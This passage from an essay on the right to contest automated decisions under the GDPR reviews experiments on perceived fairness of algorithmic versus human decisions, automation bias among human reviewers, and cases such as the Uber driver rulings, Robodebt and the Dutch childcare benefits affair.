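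This is a sensible response to the worry that reviewers defer to machines, and regulators can enforce it without waiting for complaints. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because the company lacked the safeguards in Article 22(3). But a duty owed to regulators doesn't replace a claim that the upholsterer can make herself, because a bank could produce an exemplary impact assessment and still leave her letter unanswered.

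Lazcoz and de Hert still treat the right to contest as the central safeguard, and human involvement as a means to it. They quote Bayamlioğlu's view that companies must make decisions contestable "at least against a human arbiter" or stop automating them. But if human involvement is a means to contesting decisions, it should not be required where people can contest them just as well without it.

The sceptics' best arguments are against human reviewers, and most of these arguments don't undermine the right to contest. A program can use the facts in the upholsterer's letter about her debts and illness, and two of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe are facts of this sort. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of an automated decision but doesn't require a human to do it.

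An opaque model need not prevent a proper answer either. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that American appeal courts assess the reasons a trial judge gives and don't try to discover what actually led to the decision. They argue that people can trust a reliable model that nobody can explain, provided its use is justifiable. A bank could likewise defend its refusal with reasons that withstand criticism, whatever happened inside the model. The comparison is limited, because appeal courts usually accept the trial court's findings of fact, and the upholsterer wants to dispute the facts.

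Some objections need people at the bank. If the upholsterer argues that a lender should not consider payments to a clinic, she is challenging the rule itself. In 2020 Huq thought machines unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. Today's models can discuss such an objection at length, so the better reason for involving people is authority. A program that reviews cases under the bank's rule can't withdraw the rule unless someone has given it that power, and few banks would want to. This is a reason to get such objections to the people who set the policy, but not to have a person read every file.

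### Three verdicts on the four loans

| | Accuracy | Fair procedure | Limits on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks a person read her form | Tell her, if that brings in more good challenges than bad ones | Tell her, because she can't answer a decision without proper notice | Tell her, because people can't check a power they don't know about |
| The refusal is correct | She has no claim once the bank knows this, but it may have to review the case to find out | She should still get a hearing, unless hearings matter only for accuracy | The bank should still have to justify itself |
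| An officer signs 200 unread letters | The signatures correct nothing | Nobody has considered her case | The signatures may help the bank to escape scrutiny |
| A better machine reviews her case | Use the machine | Use it if it is impartial and her arguments can change the result | Use it if the bank doesn't have the last word |

The better machine is the only case in which the ownership of the reviewing program matters. Who runs the program makes no difference to the argument from accuracy if the error figures are right. On grounds of fair procedure and limits on power, the upholsterer can object that the bank chose the program, can adjust it and profits from its decisions. Replacing the program with a loan officer wouldn't meet that objection, because the bank also chooses and pays the officer. An ombudsman who used the same program to review the bank's refusals would meet it much better.

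## Experiments and surveys on how people take automated decisions

When the bank's program refuses the upholsterer a loan, she may resent the machine, the refusal, the lack of reasons or the fact that nobody asked for her side. These usually occur together, so a survey of refused borrowers can't easily separate them. Experiments with invented cases can separate them by changing one feature at a time. For instance, if a chance to reply makes people rate a machine as highly as a person, they mostly wanted a say, and a program might give them one.

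Most of these researchers ask participants how fair the procedure was, often on a scale from 1 to 7, so the answers reflect how ordinary people see procedural justice. Researchers ask less often about dignity or autonomy, and rarely about distress.

### The size of the gap

For *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked 1,710 Americans in September 2020 to read about a man who loses a legal case. He is either refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail before his trial, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers also varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow how the decision was made. Participants who read about an algorithm rated the procedure 0.47 points lower on average than those who read about a human. When the researchers repeated the bail case with 5,086 people in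 March 2021, the gap was 0.58 points.

A gap of 0.58 is about a third of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely ratings spread. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about a human judge would give the higher rating roughly six times in ten, with ties split equally. People rate a procedure lower when a machine decides, but this difference explains only a small part of the variation in ratings.

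The gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. If people shared Susienka's view that a human must bear the weight of the gravest decisions, the gap should be much wider for the prison sentence than for the camera. It was wider, but the differences among the three figures are small enough to be due to chance.

People who rate automated decision-makers lower than human ones may still choose them. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* reports a survey in which respondents started with either a human or an algorithm and could then switch. Overall, 52.2 per cent chose the algorithm. The law article *Worse Than Human?* (2022) also reports that consumers are often happy to let an algorithm decide, especially when it offers a practical advantage. The upholsterer could think a loan officer fairer and still prefer a program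 that answers today. Her preference makes sense if fairness is one consideration among several, but it would be hard to understand if she thought the program violated something inviolable.

### Bad news and missing reasons

In Pfeuffer's online experiment with 929 people, a program allocated resources in four different scenarios. The strongest single predictor of how fair people found it was whether the decision was favourable. This is a good reason to distrust people's complaints or praise when a decision has just gone against them or in their favour. But favourability can't explain the gap in John Smith's case, because he loses in every version.

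Missing reasons explain much more of the gap. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions, about an asylum seeker who wants to move closer to his sister, a mother who wants a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's course. Some participants saw notices signed by an official, while others saw unsigned notices that began by stating that the decision was fully automated. The notices also gave different kinds of reasons. The table shows how much each kind raised the fairness rating compared with a letter that gave no reasons. Its examples come from the daycare letter, but the figures cover all three decisions.

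| What the letter added | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A bare reference to the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria, such as capacity and distance from home | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria, and that she could have had an offer from a centre further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria, and that the centres she chose had no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

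Without reasons, people rated the automated decision 0.58 points below the human one. With reasons about the particular case, the difference shrank to about 0.2. It almost disappeared for the university place but remained at 0.26 to 0.36 for daycare. An automated decision that gave the actual cause scored about 0.64 points higher than a human decision that gave no reasons. If people see loans the same way, they would think an automated loan decision with reasons fairer than a loan officer's decision without them.

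These results fit grounds based on information, such as autonomy and fair procedure, much better than they fit a demand for human judgment. But the ratings don't reliably show which information people need. Participants rated a decision higher when it came with a bare reference to the regulations, even though this told them nothing about the case. They also rated counterfactual explanations about as highly as causal ones. The upholsterer might think a letter that mentions only her income is fair, because she wouldn't know that it left out the false debt.

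Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on decisions such as loans and insurance quotes. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same people saw several styles. People who saw only one style reacted more to the scenario than to the explanation. A refused borrower normally receives one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so a regulator that relies on complaints may be slow to learn about bad explanations.

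### Having a say without a human

In the algorithmic version of John Smith's hearing, he speaks to a computer that transcribes his words for the algorithm. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points, and Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in this effect between a human judge and an algorithm. A method that outsiders could follow raised them by another 0.30 points.

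Together, those improvements are about as large as the gap, so an algorithm that hears John and decides by a method he can follow seems roughly as fair as a human judge who does neither. A human judge who also heard him and used a clear method would still score about half a point higher than the algorithm. In the German experiment, individual reasons narrowed the gap, because they raised the ratings of automated decisions by more than those of human ones.

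The experiment closest to the upholsterer's case dates from 2023 and forms part of a doctoral thesis, Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*. In it, 267 people read about Kim, whose bank has rejected an online application for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. The versions differed in three safeguards:

- **Explanation.** Kim either learned only what information the bank had used, or also learned how much each item counted and what would have changed the result.
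- **Human oversight.** The decision was fully automated, or a bank employee checked it if the program was unsure.
- **Contesting.** Kim had no appeal, could send objections and new information to the same system, or could ask a different human to decide afresh on the information already in the file.

The chance to contest clearly raised ratings of the procedure, accounting for 14 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Explanations accounted for 22 per cent of the corresponding variation in ratings of the information Kim received. Human oversight had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure, and the results were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one.

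Participants rated the two forms of appeal about equally, although in one the reviewer was often the same program that had refused Kim. This is direct evidence that people can see a right to contest as valuable without a right to human intervention. The evidence would be stronger if the appeals had differed only in who heard them, but the program could consider new information and the human couldn't. The advantage of a fuller hearing may therefore have cancelled out the advantage of a human reviewer. A version in which a human also considered new information would settle this.

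People did rate the human appeal higher on one question, whether the procedure was ethical. Yurrita Semperena suggests that they may want a human reviewer on moral grounds. But this result comes from an exploratory analysis of many questions, where one or two differences can easily appear by chance.

Neither appeal made participants think that Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the system and −0.65 with an appeal to a human. Participants did agree that an appeal made it possible to correct the decision. For anyone who values being heard for its own sake, the low voice ratings are a more serious problem than the small difference between the two kinds of reviewer.

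The same thesis also contains contrary evidence from interviews. Yurrita Semperena asked people who had rented out their homes about an Amsterdam system for detecting illegal holiday lets. They mostly accepted that an algorithm might make the initial decision, but insisted on a human reviewer when they contested it. They also thought it unfair that an innocent person should have to contest a false accusation. The difference may be partly because an accusation of breaking the law is more threatening than a refused loan. Interviewees could also ask for a human reviewer without giving anything up.

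In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people prefer human review because they expect a human to be easier to influence and hope this will get them a better result. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued interacting with a reviewer because they could influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer had understood. The wish to be understood could support a right to human intervention. The wish for a reviewer who is easier to sway is natural, but a bank doesn't owe applicants such a reviewer, and less persuasive applicants may be disadvantaged.

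### A human who hardly looks

Many organisations let a program do most of the work but keep a human in the process. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants, using sentencing, bail and arbitration cases. Some participants read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. The human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to NJB's seminar announcement of the same title.

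Even minimal human scrutiny closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals, who may have less faith that a judge's brief review will correct a program's errors. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad automated process look legitimate.

Smaller studies disagree. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, had 264 people rate a legal decision and also found that a combination of human and AI seemed about as fair as a human alone. But in *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Merz, Shollo and Hopf, 2026), 224 people considered ethically sensitive decisions and rated the combination below both the human and the AI acting alone. Explanations didn't eliminate the difference. Merz and colleagues think people feel uneasy when it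 is unclear how the human and the machine share the work. In Kim's case, human oversight made no difference.

The largest study deserves the most weight, but the studies also divided decisions between people and programs differently. In the largest study, the human clearly had the last word, while in Kim's case the employee looked only at decisions the program was unsure about, so perhaps no human ever saw the application. People may accept a mixed process when they know that a person decides, and otherwise find it little comfort. That would fit all four results, though it needs a direct test.

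Participants in these experiments would probably give high ratings to the loan officer who signs two hundred unread letters. In the German study, people gave higher ratings to notices whose only signs of a human decision were the official's signature and the absence of a sentence about automation. Anyone who used fairness ratings to measure respect for dignity would therefore approve of the officer.

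### Why people prefer the human

To explain the gap, Chen and colleagues asked their 5,086 participants four more questions about the bail decision: how often the decision-maker would be right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had had a chance to speak. They then estimated how much of the gap each belief accounted for.

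| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29% |
| Thoroughness | 27% |
| Understanding John's perspective | 12% |
| Giving John a voice | 2% |

Both versions of the case described the decision-maker as highly accurate, but participants still thought the algorithm was more likely to be wrong. If people object to machines mainly because they expect more mistakes, a good record could remove much of the objection. Belief in the decision-maker's understanding, the factor closest to what Susienka means by recognition, accounts for a smaller part of the objection.

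These shares depend on strong assumptions. The researchers assigned the decision-maker at random but couldn't assign people's beliefs, so someone who disliked the algorithm for another reason may have marked down its accuracy as well. The figure for voice means only that a lack of voice explains little of the difference between the ratings of the human and the machine, since a hearing still raised the ratings of both.

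*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, which combined 21 interviews with an experiment on 223 people, likewise found that the decision-maker's identity affects fairness ratings through perceived ability and integrity. Perceived benevolence also varied with the decision-maker but didn't explain the effect on fairness ratings. In Merz and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, it explained most of the low ratings for the mixed arrangement. People seem to want competence and honesty in a decision-maker, but it is less clear how much they care about kindness.

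Some people do complain about dignity when they explain their ratings. Binns and colleagues found concerns about arbitrariness, generalising from other people and indignity in their participants' comments. Demir and colleagues found that AI judges scored lower on both procedural fairness and interactional fairness, which is about how a process treats the people in it. So philosophers and constitutional lawyers aren't the only people who raise the objection. However, comments show that some people have a concern but give little evidence of how many do, and a low score for interactional fairness could as easily reflect coldness as disrespect.

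In Kim's case, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement and 17 wanted the bank to consider individual circumstances. But 39 thought the system helped remove human bias, and 47 valued its speed. Some participants may have given more than one of these answers. The comments about bias fit Huq's view that dignity can be a reason to prefer a machine.

### Felt autonomy, self-image and distress

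Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, measured how autonomous people felt under monitoring in four experiments, with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. Participants recalled being under surveillance, came up with ideas while a human or an algorithm monitored and evaluated them, or imagined working in a call centre. In three of the experiments, they felt less autonomous under the algorithm than under a human. In the two that involved producing ideas, they also performed worse under the algorithm.

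These results concern surveillance, so they bear less on a single loan refusal than on the years in which the upholsterer keeps her bank statement tidy in case a program reads it. In the call-centre experiment, workers' sense of autonomy fell less when the monitoring was meant to help them develop rather than to evaluate them, and this did not require replacing the algorithm with a person. That fits the argument from autonomy, which puts useful information ahead of human involvement. But people can feel more or less autonomous than they are. The upholsterer, for example, may feel entirely free while a secret rule closes off half her options.

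The best evidence on self-image concerns favourable decisions. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies of how consumers react when a company accepts or rejects them. People were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a human, because they found it easier to see a human's favourable decision as a reflection of themselves. For rejections, the difference was smaller. If automated decisions damaged people's view of themselves, we would expect the effect to be clearest among those rejected. Instead, the main effect seems to be that successful applicants feel less pride. The upholsterer might be a little less pleased with a loan from a program than with one from a loan officer, but that is far from a serious interference with her mind.

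Very few experiments seem to have tested whether an automated refusal causes stress, helplessness or lasting changes in self-image. Ratings of John's bail hearing or Kim's loan can't show these effects, because the participants had nothing to lose. The claim that machines people can't argue with do special psychological harm therefore still depends largely on cases such as the Dutch benefits affair and Robodebt.

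A lender could run a more informative experiment without refusing anyone at random. It could randomly assign a person or a program to answer each appeal, keep the content of the answers the same, and ask applicants a month later how they were sleeping and whether they thought their appeal had made any difference. If those who heard from the program were much worse off, defenders of psychological integrity would have the evidence they now lack. If there was no difference, they would have reason to prefer a prompt program to a slow reviewer.

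### From ratings to rights

Participants in these experiments mostly judge problems that affect strangers, and they do it quickly. Kim's participants came from a website that pays people to take part in studies, and half of them finished in under eight minutes. In the Amsterdam interviews, a few participants admitted that they would have skipped the information sheet if the interview hadn't required them to read it. Some thought of their objections only while reading it. People who have actually been refused something may care more than these participants did but be less informed.

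Attitudes may also change as people get used to the technology. Chen and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT came out, and John's computer only transcribed what he said. Neither his case nor Kim's let participants argue with a program that reads a letter, asks about the hospital stay and defends its answer. Current models can do this, so researchers could now test such a program directly. The 2026 studies suggest that fully automated judges still carry a penalty, but they don't settle whether it would remain if people could have a good conversation with the program.

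Perceived fairness can matter whether or not it matches what people are owed. Henning and Langenbach cite research linking it to people's willingness to obey the law and cooperate with officials. Governments therefore have a practical reason to avoid procedures that people resent, even if people resent them because they are mistaken about accuracy. But an empty reference to the regulations, or a signature from someone who hasn't read the decision, would create some of the same goodwill. A government that relied on these would gain compliance by misleading people, and a right to contest should help people resist that kind of treatment.

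Averages also don't show how much people disagree. If roughly half of people would choose an algorithm, as in the Brookings survey, requiring a human reviewer for every applicant would go against the wishes of that half. Offering a human reviewer to anyone who asks would respect more people's preferences, but the bank would have to pay for it and other applicants might wait longer. A preference alone also doesn't show that the bank owes anyone a human reviewer.

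## Records of human review and contestation in practice

If the upholsterer asks for human intervention, somebody at the bank will open her file and probably see the program's refusal first. The review can make the decision more accurate only if that person notices what the program got wrong.

### Reviewers who see the score first

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green compared the role these policies give reviewers with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that most reviewers can't perform it.

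Some human reviewers defer too much to the algorithm. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Other reviewers overrule the algorithm, but in the wrong cases. American judges have often detained defendants whom a risk assessment recommended for release and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A bank therefore can't solve the problem just by telling its reviewers to be more independent.

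Newer medical experiments show how strong deference can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly on their own and struggled to recognise biased models. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Explanations of the model's results recovered only about two of those points, which could be chance.

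In both experiments, the reviewers had the image or the case notes and a machine's output, but no letter from the patient pointing out a mistake. Green mentions a more encouraging example from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. They overrode many of the program's errors. They also handle the report itself, so they may have information that the program lacks. Like Huq's evidence on probation officers, the experiments' findings count less against a reviewer who has new facts to check.

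Many people don't know they can ask for a review, or can't afford to pursue one. So Green would instead require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm. Lazcoz and de Hert's impact assessment would put a similar burden of proof on companies.

A reviewer who simply defers to the score neither improves accuracy nor gives the person recognition. The right to contest can do either only if the law also regulates what reviewers see and how much time they have.

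### How many people contest, and how many win

The GDPR doesn't require companies to count requests for human intervention or publish the results, so nobody knows how often people in the upholsterer's position use Article 22(3) or how often they succeed. The most comparable figures come from other countries and other kinds of decision.

The most useful study, and one of the oldest, is a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission report on 1,001 consumers whom researchers had helped to check their credit reports. About a quarter found a mistake that might matter. Of those who disputed something, four in five got at least one report changed. Five per cent of the whole group ended up in a better risk category, so they might have been paying too much for credit. The researchers approached people who had not complained, so the study covers mistakes among ordinary borrowers as well as those who appeal. However,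 it measured only mistakes in records, and a person with an accurate record can still get a bad decision.

Appeal statistics are harder to interpret. Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of public health insurance for older Americans. Its insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, according to KFF, an American health research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of those refusals, and 81.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

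About four in five appeals succeeded, but the overturned refusals make up less than 10 per cent of all refusals, and nobody reviewed the 88 per cent that went unchallenged. From these figures alone, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if all the unchallenged ones were right, to about 98 per cent, if they were all wrong. Some appeals also succeed because a doctor sends in a missing document, in which case the refusal may have been reasonable when the insurer made it.

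The figures also don't separate automated refusals from human ones. Decisions made by people can also have high reversal rates. In recent years, British tribunals have ruled for the claimant in most of the appeals they heard about the main disability benefit, where people made the original decisions.

Someone concerned with accuracy needs to know how well appeals work. Better statistics would show that, but they would not explain why anyone is owed an appeal.

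### What Uber called human review

The best-documented dispute about human review in Europe concerns four Uber drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber closed their accounts and accused them of fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that three of them got messages that didn't explain what they had supposedly done. Uber told all four that its decision was final. They went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that a program had made the decision without meaningful human involvement and that Uber had given them no chance to reply. They also asked for information about how the decision was made.

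Uber answered that people had decided to close the drivers' accounts. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of its risk team then examined the case. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. Both had to agree before a driver lost an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, and the district court accepted this process as human intervention.

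In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the cases of three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained what influence its employees had on the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), Uber also hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The judges considered the reviews not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers.

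The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the judges thought the interview made genuine human involvement plausible.

In ruling on Article 22, the judges asked whether a person had really taken part in the decision, and they treated a conversation with the driver as good evidence of it. The ruling didn't depend on whether any of the four drivers had committed fraud, and an interview doesn't prove that an accusation is true. In practice, Article 22 protected the drivers' chance to be heard much better than it protected them from mistakes. That fits procedural justice and the version of the dignity argument that says people must be able to answer back.

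The court decided two related cases on the same day. In one, six British drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their ratings. In the other, drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, asked about the allocation of rides, their "earning profile" and a score for how likely they were to commit fraud (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The court granted most of these requests. Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that the companies had to disclose the factors they used and roughly how much each counted, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. The companies could protect some trade secrets, but couldn't use them to withhold everything.

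However, the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person has the final say, and notes that the Austrian regulator had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Under the Amsterdam reading, the three drivers whom Uber had ignored in the fraud case were entitled to information about the decision, but the court didn't order the same for the driver whom Uber had interviewed. That is hard to defend on grounds of autonomy, since an interview doesn't tell a driver how the software works.

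### Winning and waiting

The drivers had won an order for information, but in October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied with it for two of them. By then the company owed €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). In April 2021 the district court had granted a different group of drivers more than information, ordering Uber to take them back, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. But Uber hadn't defended that case, so nobody had tested its arguments.

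Regulators have more power than individual drivers, but they can take even longer. In 2020 a French human rights group complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found no human involvement when Uber blocked drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, or temporarily or permanently over low ratings. This happened between 2018 and 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber says that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825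 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

A fine of this size gives other companies a strong reason to change their procedures, which is what people worried about unaccountable power want, but it does much less for a driver who lost a year's income in 2019.

Organisations supported all the drivers in the April 2023 cases and the French complaint. In the April 2023 cases, these were a British drivers' union and a data rights group, Worker Info Exchange. Ropes & Gray reports that the union said it had seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers claimed that Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud and dismissed them without recourse. Nobody has checked how many of those claims were justified, but almost none ended in a judgment, so the four drivers' cases show little about what usually happens.

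Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues, in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, see Article 22 as part of a longer tradition in which workers gained a say in how employers use technology, for example through works councils. This collective reading fits how drivers have used the right, and it supports the argument from limits on power. It helps the upholsterer less, because the upholsterer has no union and has never met the bank's other rejected applicants.

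### Evidence to argue with

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people who want to contest a decision need evidence more than an explanation. An applicant who learns that her score was 0.73 still can't check whether it is right. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, covering work, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms, and recorded how much evidence about the system the claimants had obtained. Stewart counted a case as a win if it ended in a favorable judgment, a favorable finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

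| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open | Won, as a share of finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The gap is very large, but Stewart warns that it doesn't show that evidence causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases, and companies often settle when the documents look bad. The access categories also partly measure how good the case was. Claimants who could make a specific, testable claim about the system, such as that it penalised people over 50, counted as having partial access, while those who could only say that it was biased counted as having none. People with a good case can usually be more specific. Only one person coded the cases, and some counts differ slightly from table to table.

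The four claimants who had received detailed explanations but no other evidence all lost. This fits Huang and Grote's argument that a true explanation can leave out facts a person needs, though four cases are too few to establish it.

Stewart also uses six American platform cases to show that evidence isn't always enough. Stewart says the courts fully examined the algorithms and the claimants still lost because of Section 230, a law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. But the courts dismissed these cases at an early stage, when judges assume that the claimants' description of the facts is true, so the claimants didn't have to prove how the algorithms worked. The Supreme Court decided one of the cases, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under the law on aiding terrorism, not Section 230. The claimants also weren't contesting decisions about themselves. Most were victims of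 violence or their relatives, who blamed platforms for spreading harmful content.

The cases do support the more modest point that a court can accept everything a claimant says about an algorithm and still find that she has no legal claim. The upholsterer might prove that payments to a clinic lowered her score by eight points, but this helps her only because the GDPR restricts the use of health data. If the bank had lowered her score for shopping at night, equally strong proof might not give her a claim.

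Like Huang and Grote, Stewart would let people query the model themselves. After a refusal, they would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the model, and could test changes to their own application up to 50 times. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant called Maria scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71, and the employer then has to justify the difference. A real American age discrimination case involved a similar change. According to the government's complaint, a woman rejected by iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company paid $365,000 to settle the case.

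With such a tool, the upholsterer could replace the €9,000 of debt in her file with the €3,000 she actually owes. Her score would rise from 25 to 31, just over the cut-off, and she could send the bank the result. No human would have to get involved until the bank disputed it. Stewart defends the proposal on grounds of fair procedure, arguing that people should lose because their evidence is weak, not because they couldn't get any. That argument doesn't depend on the doubtful figures, and it would hold even if most people who tested the model found nothing wrong.

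### Workers and the Digital Omnibus

Employees and drivers have often obtained their evidence by asking for copies of their personal data under the GDPR. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would affect such requests. They applied the proposed rules to the facts of four workplace disputes that had ended in enforcement or a successful legal claim, including those against Uber and Ola.

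They conclude that workers would have found it harder to win, as Turki reported in November 2026. An employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute, which isn't a data protection purpose. Workers might have to make narrower requests or hire a lawyer to get records that the employer already has. Uber could also argue more easily that its contracts with drivers made automated fraud detection necessary, even if a person could have done the job.

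The first of these dangers seems more serious. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that workplace data rights are widely underenforced across ten EU countries. It also describes access requests as one of the few areas where enforcement at work has been effective, especially in countries where workers can't otherwise make an employer disclose documents before a trial. Employers have a reasonable complaint too. Under the Court of Justice's case law, they can't refuse a request just because the person wants the data for a purpose other than data protection. The German employers' confederation's *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (BDA, 2026) argues that this has made requests harder to handle. But a driver who wants data to contest an automated dismissal is using a right that the GDPR itself grants, so a court could well decide that this is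 a data protection purpose, whatever else the driver hopes to gain.

The study may overstate the second danger. Even if Uber could show that automation was necessary for its contracts, it would still have to provide the safeguards in Article 22(3). Three of the four drivers in the fraud case had no chance to give their side, so Uber might have lost anyway.

The study is an exercise in legal reasoning, and different judges might apply the new wording differently. It also starts from cases that workers won, so it leaves out those who lost under the present rules or never found out enough to complain.

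### Robodebt

In most of these disputes the records contain little about how people felt. The inquiries into two public scandals contain a great deal.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Claimants reported their income every fortnight, and the government compared those reports with yearly figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match, it often divided the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

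Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while she was on benefits. Her yearly income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The average made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits, so she appeared to owe the government money.

Computers compared the records, sent out letters and calculated many of the debts. But people chose the averaging method, although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it had no proper basis in law. People also dropped the checks that staff had previously made, such as asking employers for pay records, and left claimants to disprove the debts. Early on, staff applied the same averaging themselves. Automation mainly increased the scale, from about 20,000 cases investigated by officials each year to about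 20,000 letters a week by late 2016.

Claimants could appeal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard social security appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court or change its method, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions of this kind. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a claimant's Federal Court case. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

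The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023. It described fear, shame, anxiety and depression, and concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Two mothers told the commission about sons who had taken their own lives after learning of debts, and the commission was confident there had been other such deaths.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

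The Dutch scandal involved much less automation. For years the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. For several years, one of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this unlawful and discriminatory. Staff who checked an application didn't learn why the model had selected it.

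People made most of the other decisions that harmed parents. Officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare. They demanded a full year's benefit back if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid a small contribution of her own, and they refused payment plans to parents they blamed for their debts. The risk model chose some of the victims, but many others came under suspicion through investigations that people had started.

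The parents could object to these decisions, but some waited years for human officials to answer. Others took their cases to human judges without success, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that a parent who had failed to prove a small payment could lose the whole benefit.

A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later. In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry, into Dutch anti-fraud policy more widely, concluded that parliament, government and the courts had all been blind to people and the law, and had ruined lives as a result.

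### Automation, error or nobody who would listen

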